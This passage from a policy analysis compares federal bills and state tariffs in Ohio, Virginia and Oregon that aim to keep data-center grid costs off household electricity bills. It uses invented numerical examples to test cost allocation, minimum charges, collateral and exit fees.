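To keep developers from splitting a project to stay under the threshold, Heinrich's bill adds together adjacent sites that share electric infrastructure and have the same or affiliated owners, and it counts later phases of a project. A company that built 300 MW in three phases would still be covered. However, the combined demand must also be "behind a single point of interconnection," the place where a customer's wires meet the grid. On a literal reading, two neighboring 140 MW sites with separate connections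 would not be covered. FERC would write the detailed criteria for which loads count, but a court might not let it ignore the single-interconnection requirement.

Landsman's bill also counts demand behind a single point of interconnection and has no rule for adjacent sites. A 90 MW campus could avoid coverage by taking 45 MW through each of two connections.

Splitting a site costs money because each connection needs its own equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 130 connection projects from 2024 in PJM, which cost an average of about $34 million each. Having to pay that cost would discourage developers from splitting sites, but if the law doesn't cover the project, the utility may spread the cost of both connections over all its customers. Congress could close most of this gap by counting all affiliated demand in the same area, however many connections it uses.

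On-site power creates another possible loophole. Heinrich's bill measures a site's demand before subtracting the power supplied by its own generators or batteries. Landsman's bill has no such rule, so the owner of a 120 MW data center with 80 MW of its own gas turbines might argue that the site's demand is only 40 MW.

The bills also differ on existing data centers. Heinrich's covers only new or expanded loads, so connection costs already in household electricity bills would stay there. If an existing 140 MW site added 20 MW, FERC would have to decide whether to count the whole site or only the addition.

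Landsman's definition has no starting date, so FERC would also take over setting the prices that existing data centers pay. The bill does not specify whether those prices should include the unpaid balance on lines that utilities have already built. If they did, data centers could take on much of the $4.36 billion cost of the 130 connection projects that the Union of Concerned Scientists counted in PJM. Two other bills would also apply to existing data centers. Debbie Dingell's December bill would require them to have federal permits from 2028, according to Edwards, and the GRID Act would give them ten years to leave the grid, according to E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress*.

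Landsman's bill exempts city- and state-owned utilities, most electric cooperatives, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the federal agencies that sell power from dams. A developer could avoid the new prices by building in an exempt utility's territory, and that utility's other customers would then bear the risk. Heinrich's bill appears to cover city-owned utilities and cooperatives if they own interstate transmission lines. Both bills exempt most of Texas, whose grid has more large customers waiting to connect than any other.

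### Which equipment counts

A data center needs a substation and a line to connect it to the grid. It may also require upgrades to nearby parts of the shared network, and it adds to the need for regional lines that serve millions of people.

On July 31, Virginia's regulators ordered Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, to create a process for charging data centers for their substations and connecting lines, according to Aton (2026), in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*. Dominion had been spreading those costs over all its customers. The regulators said equipment deeper in the network called for "a more deliberate approach" and that they might deal with it later. The table compares the order with the two federal bills.

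| Equipment | GRID Savings Act | No Harm Data Centers Act | Virginia order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the grid | The data center pays 100 percent | Data centers pay the full cost | The data center pays whatever its regular transmission charges do not cover |
| Upgrades to the shared network | The data center pays first and gets credits later | Data centers pay the full cost | Undecided |
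| Regional lines | Current division of costs stays, but a data center may volunteer to pay | Data centers pay the full cost of lines tied to their growing demand | Undecided |

A fourth bill, the Power for the People Act, would direct FERC to make data centers pay for the local transmission upgrades they require, according to the *Power for the People Fact Sheet* from Congressman Tonko's office.

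The usual test of what a customer caused is whether the utility would have built the equipment "but for" that customer. The answer is easy for a substation that serves one data center. Heinrich's bill assigns the cost of equipment directly to a customer if it is for that customer's "sole use or benefit." For the shared network, the bill counts any upgrade "required to accommodate" the customer, which is a version of the "but for" test.

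This test is hard to apply to shared lines because several customers can cause the same upgrade. Suppose a line has 100 MW to spare, and any growth beyond that requires a $60 million upgrade. Two data centers apply for 80 MW each. The utility would not need the upgrade if either one withdrew, so under the test each is responsible for the full $60 million. If the utility studies them in order of application, the first pays nothing and the second pays everything, even though they use the line equally.

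With three such applicants, the test fails in the other direction. If any one of them withdrew, the other two would still need 160 MW, so the utility would still build the upgrade. On a strict reading, none of the three is responsible, and all customers would share the bill. Regulators can avoid both results by studying the applicants as a group and dividing the cost according to how much each one uses the line. FERC adopted group studies for new power plants in 2023.

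It is also hard to decide what a data center should pay when it speeds up a project the utility had already planned. Suppose a utility planned to replace a $50 million line in ten years, and a data center forces it to do so now. Other customers would have needed the new line eventually. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, spending the $50 million now instead of in ten years adds about $27 million to the project's present-value cost. Charging the data center the full $50 million would spare other customers a cost they would have had anyway, while charging it nothing would make them pay early for the data center's benefit.

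Landsman's bill avoids the strict test by using much broader language, covering the full cost of lines built for reliability "during periods of increasing demand for electric energy from data centers." Read literally, this could include a line that a utility needed mainly for new housing, if demand from data centers was rising at the same time. FERC would probably interpret it more narrowly, because the bill also requires the prices to be just and reasonable. The bill doesn't specify how to divide the costs among data centers, so one that opened in 2015 could have to pay for a line that a new one needed in 2028.

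Heinrich's bill is narrower and would not change who pays for the regional lines in PJM's plan. The Maryland ratepayer advocate's complaint about who pays for those lines is pending at FERC. The bill would not affect that case, so the advocate could still win.

Heinrich's bill would do more to help regulators with local projects. It would require that state commissions be told what each large customer's equipment costs, how regulators classified it and who is paying for it. Maryland's regulators now receive a combined figure instead. But the bill does not require publication, so households and their advocates might have to ask a commission for the numbers.

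### How to set the charge

Regulators can add the cost of new equipment to the cost of the whole system and bill every customer an average share, or they can assign it directly to the customer that needed the equipment. Full incremental cost, a broader measure, is the difference between what the whole electricity system costs with that customer and without it. It can include costs far from the site, such as another power plant.

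Incremental cost can also be lower than the price of the equipment. If $200 million in new lines lets a utility skip $30 million in repairs, the incremental cost is $170 million. The weakness of this approach is that the utility has to model what the system would cost without the customer, which nobody can observe, and the customer can dispute every assumption.

Vindman's bill uses incremental cost, as does the standard that the Ratepayer Protection Act would ask states to consider. The bipartisan FAIR Data Act is similar. Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, one of its sponsors, said it would make companies cover the "added costs" of their projects, according to the office of the other sponsor, Representative Riley, a New York Democrat. How much Vindman's bill would protect households depends on its size threshold and how it calculates the cost, but Edwards's description includes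 neither.

This example shows how much the method matters. The invented utility from the first section has 500,000 households that draw 1,800 MW at the peak and other customers that draw 1,200 MW. A 300 MW data center joins it and needs $200 million of equipment that will last 40 years. The equipment's first-year cost is $24 million, made up of $5 million in depreciation, $16 million for the 8 percent return and $3 million for upkeep.

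If all customers share the $24 million annual cost in proportion to their peak demand, households pay 1,800/3,300 of it, or about 55 percent. That is $13.1 million a year, or $2.18 a month for each household. The data center pays only $2.2 million a year for equipment the utility built to serve it. Under direct assignment, the data center pays the full $24 million.

To see whether households gain or lose overall, we also have to count the existing transmission system, which costs $120 million a year. Without the data center, each household would pay $12.00 a month for it.

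| What the data center pays for | Its payment in the first year | Each household's monthly transmission charge |
|---|---|---|
| An average share of all equipment, old and new | $13.1 million | $13.09 |
| All the new equipment, and nothing for the existing system | $24.0 million | $12.00 |
| All the new equipment, plus a share of the existing system | $34.9 million | $10.91 |

In this case, average pricing adds $1.09 a month to each household's bill, because the data center needs twice as much new equipment as its payments toward the existing system can offset. If the data center pays only for the new equipment, household bills stay the same. They fall only if it also pays its share of the existing system.

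A promise to protect households could therefore mean preventing an increase in their bills, which requires the charge in the middle row, or lowering their bills, which requires the charge in the bottom row. Developers object that the bottom-row charge means paying twice for the same service. FERC has generally agreed with them in its transmission pricing policy, which lets a utility charge a customer the higher of average or incremental cost, but not both.

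### When the data center pays

If the data center pays the $200 million before construction, the utility invests none of its own money in the equipment. The equipment then adds nothing to the rate base, the investment on which a utility earns its return, so the utility has no depreciation or return to collect from other customers. The first-year cost drops from $24 million to the $3 million for upkeep. The law still has to assign the cost of upkeep, because sharing it would cost each household 27 cents a month.

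Over 40 years, the return on $200 million would come to $328 million. If the data center pays up front, that amount stays off electricity bills, but the data center has to raise the money and pay its own lenders or investors. The utility loses the profit it would have earned, so it has a reason to prefer owning the equipment, even where it doesn't object to charging the data center. In the Virginia case, Dominion and the technology companies asked regulators to give earlier measures more time before making more changes, according to Aton. Lost profit may have been part of Dominion's reasoning, but Aton does not report that it was.

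Virginia's up-front payment, called a contribution in aid of construction, covers only the part of the cost that the data center's transmission charges will not. If Dominion spent $200 million on a connection and expected to recover $120 million of it through those charges, the data center would pay $80 million at the start. The $120 million could not also help pay for the existing grid. Aton reports that the order should still move hundreds of millions of dollars in costs away from the public, but regulators have yet to settle the details.

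The alternative is a special charge spread over many years, which the Ratepayer Protection Act would direct states to consider, according to Evans's office. The data center in the example would pay $24 million in the first year and gradually less after that. This is easier for a developer that cannot raise $200 million before it has any income. But after ten years, the data center would have repaid only $50 million of the investment. If it then closed, other customers could owe the remaining $150 million unless the contract included a deposit or a minimum charge, which is a payment for reserved power capacity whether or not the customer uses it.

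Heinrich's bill requires large customers to pay for their connections or provide financial security for them. They would pay up front for upgrades to the shared network, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*. They could also choose to build the equipment themselves. Landsman's bill puts the costs into data centers' electricity prices. This suggests payment over years, although FERC might approve an up-front charge as part of those prices.

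Heinrich argues that large users should pay up front because new power plants already do. His bill would hold the largest users to "the same basic rules" that have applied to new plants for two decades, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay* (2026). The comparison supports the idea that a private company can pay for its own effect on the grid, but it also suggests that the rules could cause delays. When a power plant developer drops out after seeing what it would owe, the utility may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it in line, because they may now need different upgrades. Many power projects have waited years to connect for this and other reasons.

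### When other customers use the same line

A data center that pays for a shared line may end up paying for service to others. Suppose that $60 million of the equipment in the example is the connection and $140 million is a network upgrade that can carry 1,000 MW. The data center uses 300 MW, and a factory and a second data center later take most of the rest without paying for the upgrade. This seems unfair to the first developer and gives every developer a reason to wait for someone else to go first. Virginia's regulators accepted part of this objection when they promised an allocation that would be "fair and reasonable — but not excessive," in a passage Aton quotes.

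Refunds work well when the next customer is large. If a second 300 MW data center arrives after five years, the upgrade has 35 of its 40 years left and a remaining value of $122.5 million. The second data center could pay the first developer half of that, about $61 million, and households would pay nothing. Refunds work less well when the new demand comes from thousands of homes and shops, because no single customer is large enough to bill.

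Under Heinrich's bill, the data center would pay for the $140 million upgrade but get the money back through credits on its regular transmission charges. With charges of about $12 million a year, the credits would last nearly 12 years, or longer if they earned interest. Under FERC's standard rules for power plants, a utility that refunds such a payment can add the cost of the upgrade to the transmission rates that everybody pays.

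If FERC applied the same approach to data centers, households would eventually share the cost of the network upgrade. At first-year costs, each household in the example would pay $12.44 a month once the credits ran out. That is 65 cents less than if customers shared the cost of all the new equipment, but 44 cents more than if the data center had not been built. The up-front payment would protect households mainly if the data center failed to open or closed early, because the data center could use the credits only while it was buying transmission service.

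Crediting these costs back to the customer is a significant weakness in a bill meant to keep costs off households, though it is uncertain whether FERC would require full credits. The bill lets FERC adapt the power-plant rules to large customers, and FERC has allowed some grid operators, including PJM, to charge power plants for upgrades without giving credits. But the bill also states that the costs "shall be credited back," which would make it hard to drop the credits completely. Under Schiff's bill, according to PolicyRisk's summary, large customers would instead pay for network upgrades through a non-refundable payment, a surcharge or another method that FERC approves. A non-refundable payment would keep the cost off household bills, but the developer would get nothing back if others used the line.

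Regulators could also divide the cost according to who benefits. If the upgrade relieves congestion that was raising prices in a nearby city, the city's residents might reasonably pay 20 percent and the data center 80 percent. That is fairer than charging either one the full cost, as long as the estimate of the benefits is sound. But the utility and the data center usually know more about the project than households do, and both may gain from a high estimate of the public benefit.

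Charging data centers as a group would avoid some of these disputes. Virginia's regulators are considering whether to spread the cost of more distant upgrades over Dominion's rate class for large loads. They would then need to show only that large loads together caused an upgrade, which would resolve the case of the three applicants. Landsman's bill would also allow this, because it bars utilities from shifting the costs to customers "other than a data center." But an efficient data center near a strong part of the grid would help pay for one built in an expensive location, so developers would have less reason to avoid such locations.

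For regional lines, Heinrich's bill offers an incentive instead of a charge. A large customer could choose to pay for all or part of a planned line and receive a right to use the transmission service the line makes possible. Its payment would reduce what other customers owe. Amazon similarly argued in Virginia that developers should be able to pay for their own infrastructure in return for a faster connection, according to Aton. Companies in a hurry might well accept the offer, since every month of delay leaves expensive computers idle.

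But a company would volunteer only when faster or more certain service was worth the price. Everyone would still pay for the lines that nobody offered to fund, including some that data centers had helped make necessary. Chris Miller of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group that took part in the Dominion case, told Aton that billions of dollars in such projects remain unresolved there, along with the cost of several new gas-fired power plants.

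## Protecting households if a data center uses less power than planned

A rule that makes data centers pay for grid equipment works only while there is a data center to bill. If a developer cancels a data center, opens it late, closes it early or uses less power than reserved, other customers usually cover the unpaid cost of that equipment.

If a data center pays for equipment up front, households don't risk having to cover the cost of that equipment later. For other equipment, several states have adopted contract terms that require a data center to keep paying whether or not it uses the power.

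### Why forecasts run too high

Asking for power costs a developer little, and a place in line is valuable. A company that wants one 500 MW site may apply to three utilities and build wherever it can connect first. If each utility counts the request, their forecasts add up to 1,500 MW for a 500 MW project. Other developers apply before they have land, financing or a tenant.

AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and other parts of the state, stopped taking data-center requests in central Ohio in March 2023 to study their effect on the grid. By May 2024, more than 50 customers were asking for over 30,000 MW at about 90 sites, according to a state order that Walmart (2025) filed in a Florida rate case. The combined demand of the utility's existing customers has peaked at 8,000 to 10,500 MW in recent years, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*.

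The state commission approved a data-center tariff on July 9, 2025, and ordered AEP Ohio to resume connecting new data centers (Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff*, 2025). Developers now have to control a specific site, pay up to $100,000 for an engineering study and sign a contract with long-term payments. The table shows how many developers stayed, using figures from New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

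| Stage | Total demand |
|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff | Over 30,000 MW |
| Developers asked for a formal study | 13,023 MW |
| Developers signed contracts, by February 2026 | 5,642 MW |

AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, as intended, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Manufacturers say the original figure was inflated. Some of the projects that dropped out may have been real ones that moved to places with easier terms, so the drop does not measure how many requests were speculative. But fewer than one in five of the requested megawatts led to a contract, and if a utility had built for all of them, its customers would have been left with a large bill.

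Even a forecast that counts only paying applicants can be far too high. AEP (2025), the utility's parent company, told PJM in September 2025 to expect 11,100 MW from new Ohio data centers. It multiplied the 13,000 MW in the study stage by 85 percent, the share of reserved power that large data centers must pay for under the tariff. The same method applied to the contracts signed by February gives about 4,800 MW.

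The 85 percent figure is a weak guide to demand because it measures the power a customer must pay for, which may differ from what it will use. In an earlier forecast, AEP used 60 percent, the tariff's minimum at the time. At that rate, the projects in the study stage would have added 7,800 MW. The stricter tariff therefore raised the forecast by about 3,300 MW, although no developer planned to use more power. The higher forecast could raise household bills because PJM buys capacity to match its forecast. It would not have affected the auctions held so far, because AEP expected the new demand to start in 2031.

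In its *Final Order* (2025) setting Dominion Energy's rates for 2026 and 2027, the Virginia State Corporation Commission counted planned data-center spending only where the customer had signed a service agreement or a construction letter was signed or pending. If Dominion builds more, it can ask to recover the cost later. This keeps households from paying in advance for projects that are only forecast, but a signed project can still fail.

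### A data center that reserves 500 MW and uses 200

Suppose the invented utility from the earlier examples spends $500 million on equipment with a 40-year life to serve a data center that reserves 500 MW. The first-year cost is 12 percent of the investment, or $60 million, which is $120,000 for each megawatt reserved. The utility sets its price at that level, but the data center draws only 200 MW. The state commission divides the shortfall among other customers by peak demand, so the 500,000 households pay 60 percent of it.

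| | No minimum charge | 85 percent minimum charge |
|---|---|---|
| Demand on the data center's bill | 200 MW | 425 MW |
| What the data center pays | $24 million | $51 million |
| Unpaid cost | $36 million | $9 million |
| Added to each household's monthly bill | $3.60 | $0.90 |

The minimum charge removes three-quarters of the shortfall. A 100 percent minimum would remove all of it.

How well a minimum payment protects households also depends on the price it applies to, and a high percentage cannot make up for a price that is too low. In the previous section's example, a 300 MW data center needed equipment that cost $24 million in the first year, but its share of the whole system's costs at the average price was only $13.1 million. An 85 percent minimum at that price would guarantee about $11.1 million, less than half the cost of the new equipment.

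### The terms in three states

Ohio, Virginia and Oregon have approved terms of this kind. The table takes Ohio's terms from AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, and Virginia's from WYDaily (2025) and Citizen Portal's *State Corporation Commission orders new GS‑5 rate class for large data‑center customers*. Oregon's terms carry out the state's 2025 POWER Act and come from the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026) and a presentation by Moser and Stevens.

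| | AEP Ohio | Dominion Energy, Virginia | Portland General Electric, Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 25 MW | 25 MW | 20 MW |
| Start date | July 23, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | July 8, 2026, for the new rates |
| Contract length | Up to 4 years of growth, plus 8 years | 14 years | 10 to 30 years, depending on size |
| Minimum charge | Up to 85 percent of reserved power | 85 percent for transmission and distribution, 60 percent for generation | 90 percent for transmission and generation, and the full cost of expanding the distribution system |

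Dominion's terms have not taken effect, so there are no results yet. Pacific Power, another Oregon utility, had proposed its own POWER Act tariff, which regulators were still reviewing in May (Oregon Public Utility Commission, *Oregon PUC Approves New Rate Structure To Protect Customers*, 2026).

### A separate rate class

Putting data centers in their own rate class lets a commission see whether they pay the full cost of their service. The commission can then set terms that would be unreasonable for a supermarket or a small factory.

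Oregon has the clearest result so far. Its regulators assigned more of the cost of recent growth to the customer classes that had grown. In July, rates for Portland General Electric's data centers and other large users rose 29 percent on average, while other customers' rates fell, according to the State of Oregon. The utility has about 963,000 customers (Oregon Public Utility Commission, *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers*, 2026). Regulators were dividing the utility's current costs, so the result is little evidence of how well Oregon's other terms would work if a data center closed.

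Oregon's largest data centers also pay a surcharge of one cent per kWh, which funds energy efficiency and other help for vulnerable customers. The surcharge applies to sites of 100 MW or more, and a site that draws a steady 100 MW would owe about $8.8 million a year.

A developer can avoid a special class by staying below the size threshold. To keep developers from splitting a project into smaller pieces, AEP Ohio adds up the demand of several buildings at one location. It also combines companies with common ownership when it calculates the minimum charge. Existing data centers are exempt unless they expand by more than 25 MW, although AEP Ohio warns that this could change.

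The definition of the class can leave other gaps. Dominion proposed to cover only customers whose average use is at least 75 percent of their peak use, according to EPRI, an electricity research institute. A site that peaked at 100 MW but averaged 70 MW would fall outside the class. Oregon instead defines data centers by their industry code and includes landlords who rent space to data-center companies.

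A separate rate class for data centers does not recover costs from a data center that has left. The commission still has to decide whether the other data centers or all customers will pay those costs.

### A long contract

A long contract keeps the data center paying, but usually for much less time than the utility needs to recover the cost of the equipment. In the 500 MW example, the utility recovers $12.5 million of its $500 million investment each year. It would still have $350 million to recover after a 12-year Ohio contract, $325 million after Virginia's 14 years, and $125 million after Oregon's maximum of 30 years.

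Walmart made this argument in the Ohio case, where it sided with the utility and the state's consumer advocate. Technology companies had proposed a rival settlement with shorter commitments. The Data Center Coalition's expert calculated that 6,407 MW of new data centers, paying a 60 percent minimum for eight years, would contribute about $2.1 billion in present value. He estimated that a new high-voltage line would cost $1.2 billion over 40 years, so the contracts would more than cover it.

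AEP Ohio replied that the growth might require three such lines. At $1.2 billion each, they would cost $3.6 billion. An 85 percent minimum would raise the expert's figure for the payments to about $3 billion, still less than the lines would cost. Even the stricter terms AEP Ohio won might therefore not cover a large expansion if the data centers left after eight years, though this calculation is rough because three lines could serve more customers than one.

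Most data centers would probably stay longer, because their owners have spent heavily on the buildings. If one left, the utility might find another customer for the line. The contract matters most where new demand is unlikely to replace the old.

The developer has to commit to a level of demand that it may not be able to predict. AEP Ohio's tariff partly addresses this by letting a customer ask the utility to transfer up to 25 percent of its reserved power to another data center, provided that the transfer leaves no stranded cost for other customers. The technology companies had asked for 50 percent.

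A developer could also try to limit its exposure by signing through a subsidiary with few assets. The utility would then have a claim on the subsidiary but perhaps not on the parent company.

### A minimum charge

With an 85 percent minimum, the data center in the example pays $27 million a year for 225 MW that it reserved but does not use. That gives its owner a good reason to reserve only what it needs. AEP Ohio's formula sets a lower minimum percentage for smaller sites. A 50 MW data center must pay for at least 36 MW, or 73 percent, and the full 85 percent applies only to sites of about 117 MW or more.

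The biggest gap comes at the start of the contract, when a data center is still adding computers. AEP Ohio lets a customer reserve as little as 50 percent of its final demand in the first year, 65 percent in the second, 80 percent in the third and 90 percent in the fourth. If the minimum charge applies to those lower amounts, the 500 MW data center could pay as little as $25.5 million in the first year for equipment that costs $60 million. The $34.5 million difference would add $3.45 a month to each household's bill, even if the project went as planned. The technology companies wanted to start at 30 percent, but Ohio's consumer advocate objected that other customers would have to cover the larger gap.

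A data center can also reserve less grid capacity by generating some of its own power. AEP Ohio allows this if the site has equipment that instantly cuts demand when its generators fail, according to Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio’s Data Center*. Without that condition, the utility might have to build for the site's full demand while the customer paid for only part of it.

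The minimum covers only specified charges. AEP Ohio's data centers can buy their electricity from competing suppliers, so the minimum protects households from the unpaid cost of wires but not of power plants. In August 2026, Ohio's regulators addressed a related risk, that a data center might drop its supplier and buy power from the utility instead. A data center that does this must now give 180 days' notice and pay the full cost of the power that AEP Ohio buys for it (Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, *PUCO sets process to protect AEP Ohio customers*, 2026).

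In Virginia, where Dominion owns power plants, the 60 percent minimum for generation is lower than the minimum for wires. This makes some sense because a utility can sell unused power to others but cannot move a substation. Still, Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticized regulators for waiting until Dominion's 2027 rate case to settle the larger question of how to divide generation costs.

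Minimum charges have opponents besides data-center companies. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) says regulators adopted the 85 percent figure without supporting analysis, and that the association's expert warned of several billion dollars in new costs for customers. Although the association represents large electricity users and its energy group signed the technology companies' settlement, the warning is plausible if utilities treat the minimum as a forecast of demand, as AEP did, and then build to match it. The same group later persuaded regulators to make AEP Ohio update other demand forecasts, and the utility cut some of them by as much as 33 percent (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *AEP Slashes Forecasts After OMA Challenge*, 2026).

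### A deposit or other collateral

A minimum charge does little to protect households if the customer cannot pay it, so AEP Ohio requires a guarantee or collateral equal to half of the minimum charges for the whole contract. In the example, those charges total $553 million ($145 million over four years of growth and $408 million over the next eight), so the guarantee or collateral is about $277 million.

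If the owner goes bankrupt after five years and the site closes, the utility will still have $437.5 million of its investment to recover, and the owner will still owe $357 million in minimum charges. Under the table's assumptions, the utility uses any money it collects to reduce the $437.5 million, and other customers pay the rest over the remaining 35 years.

| What the utility collects | Unpaid balance | Added to each household's monthly bill in the first year |
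|---|---|---|
| The full $277 million in collateral | $161 million | $2.50 |
| No collateral, and 10 percent of the remaining minimum charges | $402 million | $5.11 |
| Nothing | $438 million | $5.50 |

If a data center goes bankrupt, the minimum charge by itself does almost nothing to protect households. Collateral cuts the damage by more than half. A bankrupt data center might stay open, since a buyer could take over the building and the contract, but that is less likely if the whole industry is in trouble. EPRI quotes Ohio's regulators on this danger, which they called "systematic, data center industry-wide risks."

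Collateral is expensive for smaller developers. If a bank charged 1 percent a year to guarantee the $277 million, the developer would pay about $2.8 million a year. The guarantee would also reduce how much the developer could borrow for construction.

The largest companies can avoid the collateral requirement. AEP Ohio exempts a customer that has credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and holds more than ten times the collateral in cash, or about $2.8 billion here. A parent company's finances count only if it also signs the contract, which reduces the risk from subsidiaries. An exempt company is unlikely to fail soon, but its finances could weaken over a 12-year contract. Households would then be exposed to its unpaid costs unless the utility could demand collateral at that point.

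To protect households before the data center opens, developers sign a letter promising to repay all of AEP Ohio's construction costs if they cancel the project or delay it by more than 12 months. When construction ends, the minimum charges replace that promise. According to Vorys, the contract starts on the date AEP Ohio expects to be able to deliver power, so a developer that finishes its own building late still has to pay.

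Pennsylvania's House has passed House Bill 1834, from Democratic Representative Robert Matzie, which would have regulators write statewide rules to keep data-center costs off other customers' bills. The rules would require security deposits to cover stranded costs in generation and the grid. The bill was awaiting a Senate vote when WHYY's *Pennsylvania Democratic lawmakers push package of bills aiming to reduce energy costs* appeared. It would also make data centers contribute to the Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program, which helps poorer households pay their energy bills. Those contributions would help people regardless of why their bills rose, but would not reduce the stranded costs.

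PECO, the Philadelphia area's utility, told WHYY that the bill would support protections the utility already has. PECO opposes a separate rate class, which it says would have unintended costs for its customers.

### An exit fee

An exit fee is a charge for leaving a contract early. AEP Ohio's data center customers can leave only after the fifth year following the growth period, and they must pay 36 months of minimum charges. With a four-year growth period, the earliest exit comes after year nine, when three years remain on the contract, so the fee equals the minimum charges the customer would have owed by staying.

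The fee discourages the data center from leaving its contract early but doesn't cover the full stranded cost. In the example, the fee is $153 million, while $387.5 million is still unpaid on the equipment after nine years. Under the technology companies' settlement, a data center could have left after year five by paying one year's charges, or left a longer contract after year seven or nine without paying a fee.

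Oregon's exit fee is stricter. According to Moser and Stevens, a departing customer pays the minimum charges for the rest of its contract plus the value of the distribution equipment the utility built for it. The fee still may not cover shared transmission lines, and an insolvent company may be unable to pay it, so exit fees work best when backed by collateral.

### The Power for the People Act

The main Democratic bill on these safeguards is the *Power for the People Act of 2026* (S. 3682), which Senator Chris Van Hollen introduced on January 15 with seven Democratic cosponsors. It covers data centers with demand above 50 MW. Its supporters include official ratepayer advocates in Maryland, New Jersey and Delaware, according to *Van Hollen Leads New Bill to Ensure Americans Aren’t Footing the Bill*, from Van Hollen's office.

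The bill would amend a 1978 law so that each state with an existing or proposed data center "shall consider" several safeguards, but no state would have to adopt any of them. The safeguards are a separate rate class, minimum charges based on requested demand, longer contracts, and higher study fees, deposits or collateral. States would have one year to start considering them and two years to decide. The bill sets no percentages or contract lengths, and its list doesn't include exit fees, though states could add them.

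On this point, the Power for the People Act is no stronger than the Ratepayer Protection Act. It also exempts utilities in states that have already acted. The Office of Rep. Paul Tonko's *Section by Section Summary of the Power for the People Act* (2026) describes this exemption as covering states where a data-center class already exists. Under the bill's broader text, a state could skip the review if its regulators had held a proceeding on a comparable standard or its legislature had voted on one, even if they rejected it.

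The transmission provision is stronger because it would be mandatory. Within 120 days, FERC would have to direct utilities to charge each connecting data center for local upgrades that would not be needed "but for" the data center. Data centers would also pay a share of the existing grid's costs. Charging for both lowered household bills in the previous section's example. FERC has generally not allowed this, so an explicit instruction from Congress would change current practice.

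But the bill does not require data centers to pay for the upgrades up front or provide collateral. If FERC let them pay over many years, households could still have to cover whatever a data center owed when it closed.

Van Hollen's bill would also create a separate queue for connecting data centers. FERC would have 180 days to write the rule, and grid operators would have another year to comply. After the rule took effect, new data centers above the threshold could connect only through the queue. Operators could delay or refuse a project that was likely to threaten reliability or make electricity less affordable for others. Projects that brought their own low-carbon power and met labor standards would get priority.

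Because a queue alone does not remove speculative requests, the bill would have FERC set disclosure rules aimed at reducing duplicate and speculative applications. If developers had to disclose every request for the same project, grid operators could count a 500 MW data center with three requests once instead of three times. The effect on forecasts would depend heavily on what FERC requires developers to disclose.

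The bill handles split sites better than Heinrich's or Landsman's does. It adds together facilities with the same owner in the same utility's area, however many connections they have, and lets FERC write further rules against evasion. FERC would need those rules to catch a developer that put each building under a different company.

Representative Paul Tonko of New York introduced the House companion, the *Power for the People Act of 2026* (H.R. 8241), on April 9 with 16 cosponsors. It proposes the same protections as the Senate bill, in nearly identical text. Both bills, like Dingell's, will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

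## Keeping data-center demand from raising the price of power

Even a data center that pays for all its grid equipment and stays open for decades can raise household bills, because its demand pushes up the market price of power when supply is scarce.

In the earlier examples, the utility's 500,000 households draw 1,800 MW at the peak and its other customers draw 1,200 MW. Suppose their power comes from a market where three groups of plants make these offers (the numbers are again invented).

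| Plants | Available output | Offer per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, wind and solar | 2,000 MW | $20 |
| Efficient gas | 1,200 MW | $40 |
| Old gas and oil | 400 MW | $100 |

With demand at 3,000 MW, the efficient gas plants set the price, and every plant that runs receives $40 per megawatt-hour. A 300 MW data center raises demand to 3,300 MW. Meeting that demand requires 100 MW from the oldest plants, so every plant that runs now receives $100. The data center pays its full bill of $30,000 an hour. The other customers use no more power, but they pay $180,000 more an hour, and the extra money goes to owners of plants whose costs have not changed.

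If supply is this tight for 200 hours a year, the price increase costs each household $3.60 a month. Direct assignment cannot prevent this increase, because the data center already pays all of its own costs.

PJM's capacity market works the same way, except that the price cap now limits the increase. The cap also limits how much households gain from a remedy. In the latest auction, the price was $325 per MW per day, but it would have been about $555 without the cap. New supply or lower demand would make shortages less likely, but capacity charges would not fall until the uncapped price dropped below $325.

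### States where one utility owns the plants

Now suppose one utility owns the same plants, their running costs equal their market offers, and a state commission sets prices to cover costs. Serving the data center raises the running costs from $80,000 to $98,000 an hour, and the average cost from $26.67 to $29.70 per MWh. If all customers pay the average, the original ones pay about $9,100 more an hour, a twentieth of their increase in the market example.

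This doesn't make utility ownership cheaper overall, because customers of a utility that owns its plants also pay to build them. Plant owners in a market have to recover that cost from the prices they receive.

A new plant is the bigger danger in these states. If the utility spends $600 million on one for the data center, the first-year cost at the 12 percent rate used earlier is $72 million. Dividing that cost among all customers by peak demand would add $6.55 a month to each household's bill. The commission can prevent that increase by charging the data center for the plant, as long as the data center stays.

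Some utilities keep the new plants separate from those that serve households. On November 19, FERC approved power contracts between Northern Indiana Public Service Company and an affiliate that the utility's owner formed to supply large loads while protecting other customers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. In Nevada, the utility NV Energy, the geothermal company Fervo and Google plan to add 115 MW of geothermal power under a special tariff, with Google paying for the grid upgrades its data centers need, according to Higgins and colleagues' plan for the Center for American Progress (CAP).

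### Requiring data centers to bring new power plants

If the data center in the market example brings a new 300 MW plant that can run for $40 per MWh or less, the price stays at $40. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced a bill in May that would make new supply a condition of connecting to the grid. His Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act would apply to facilities with peak demand above 50 MW, counting several facilities at one site together. FERC would have a year to write the rules.

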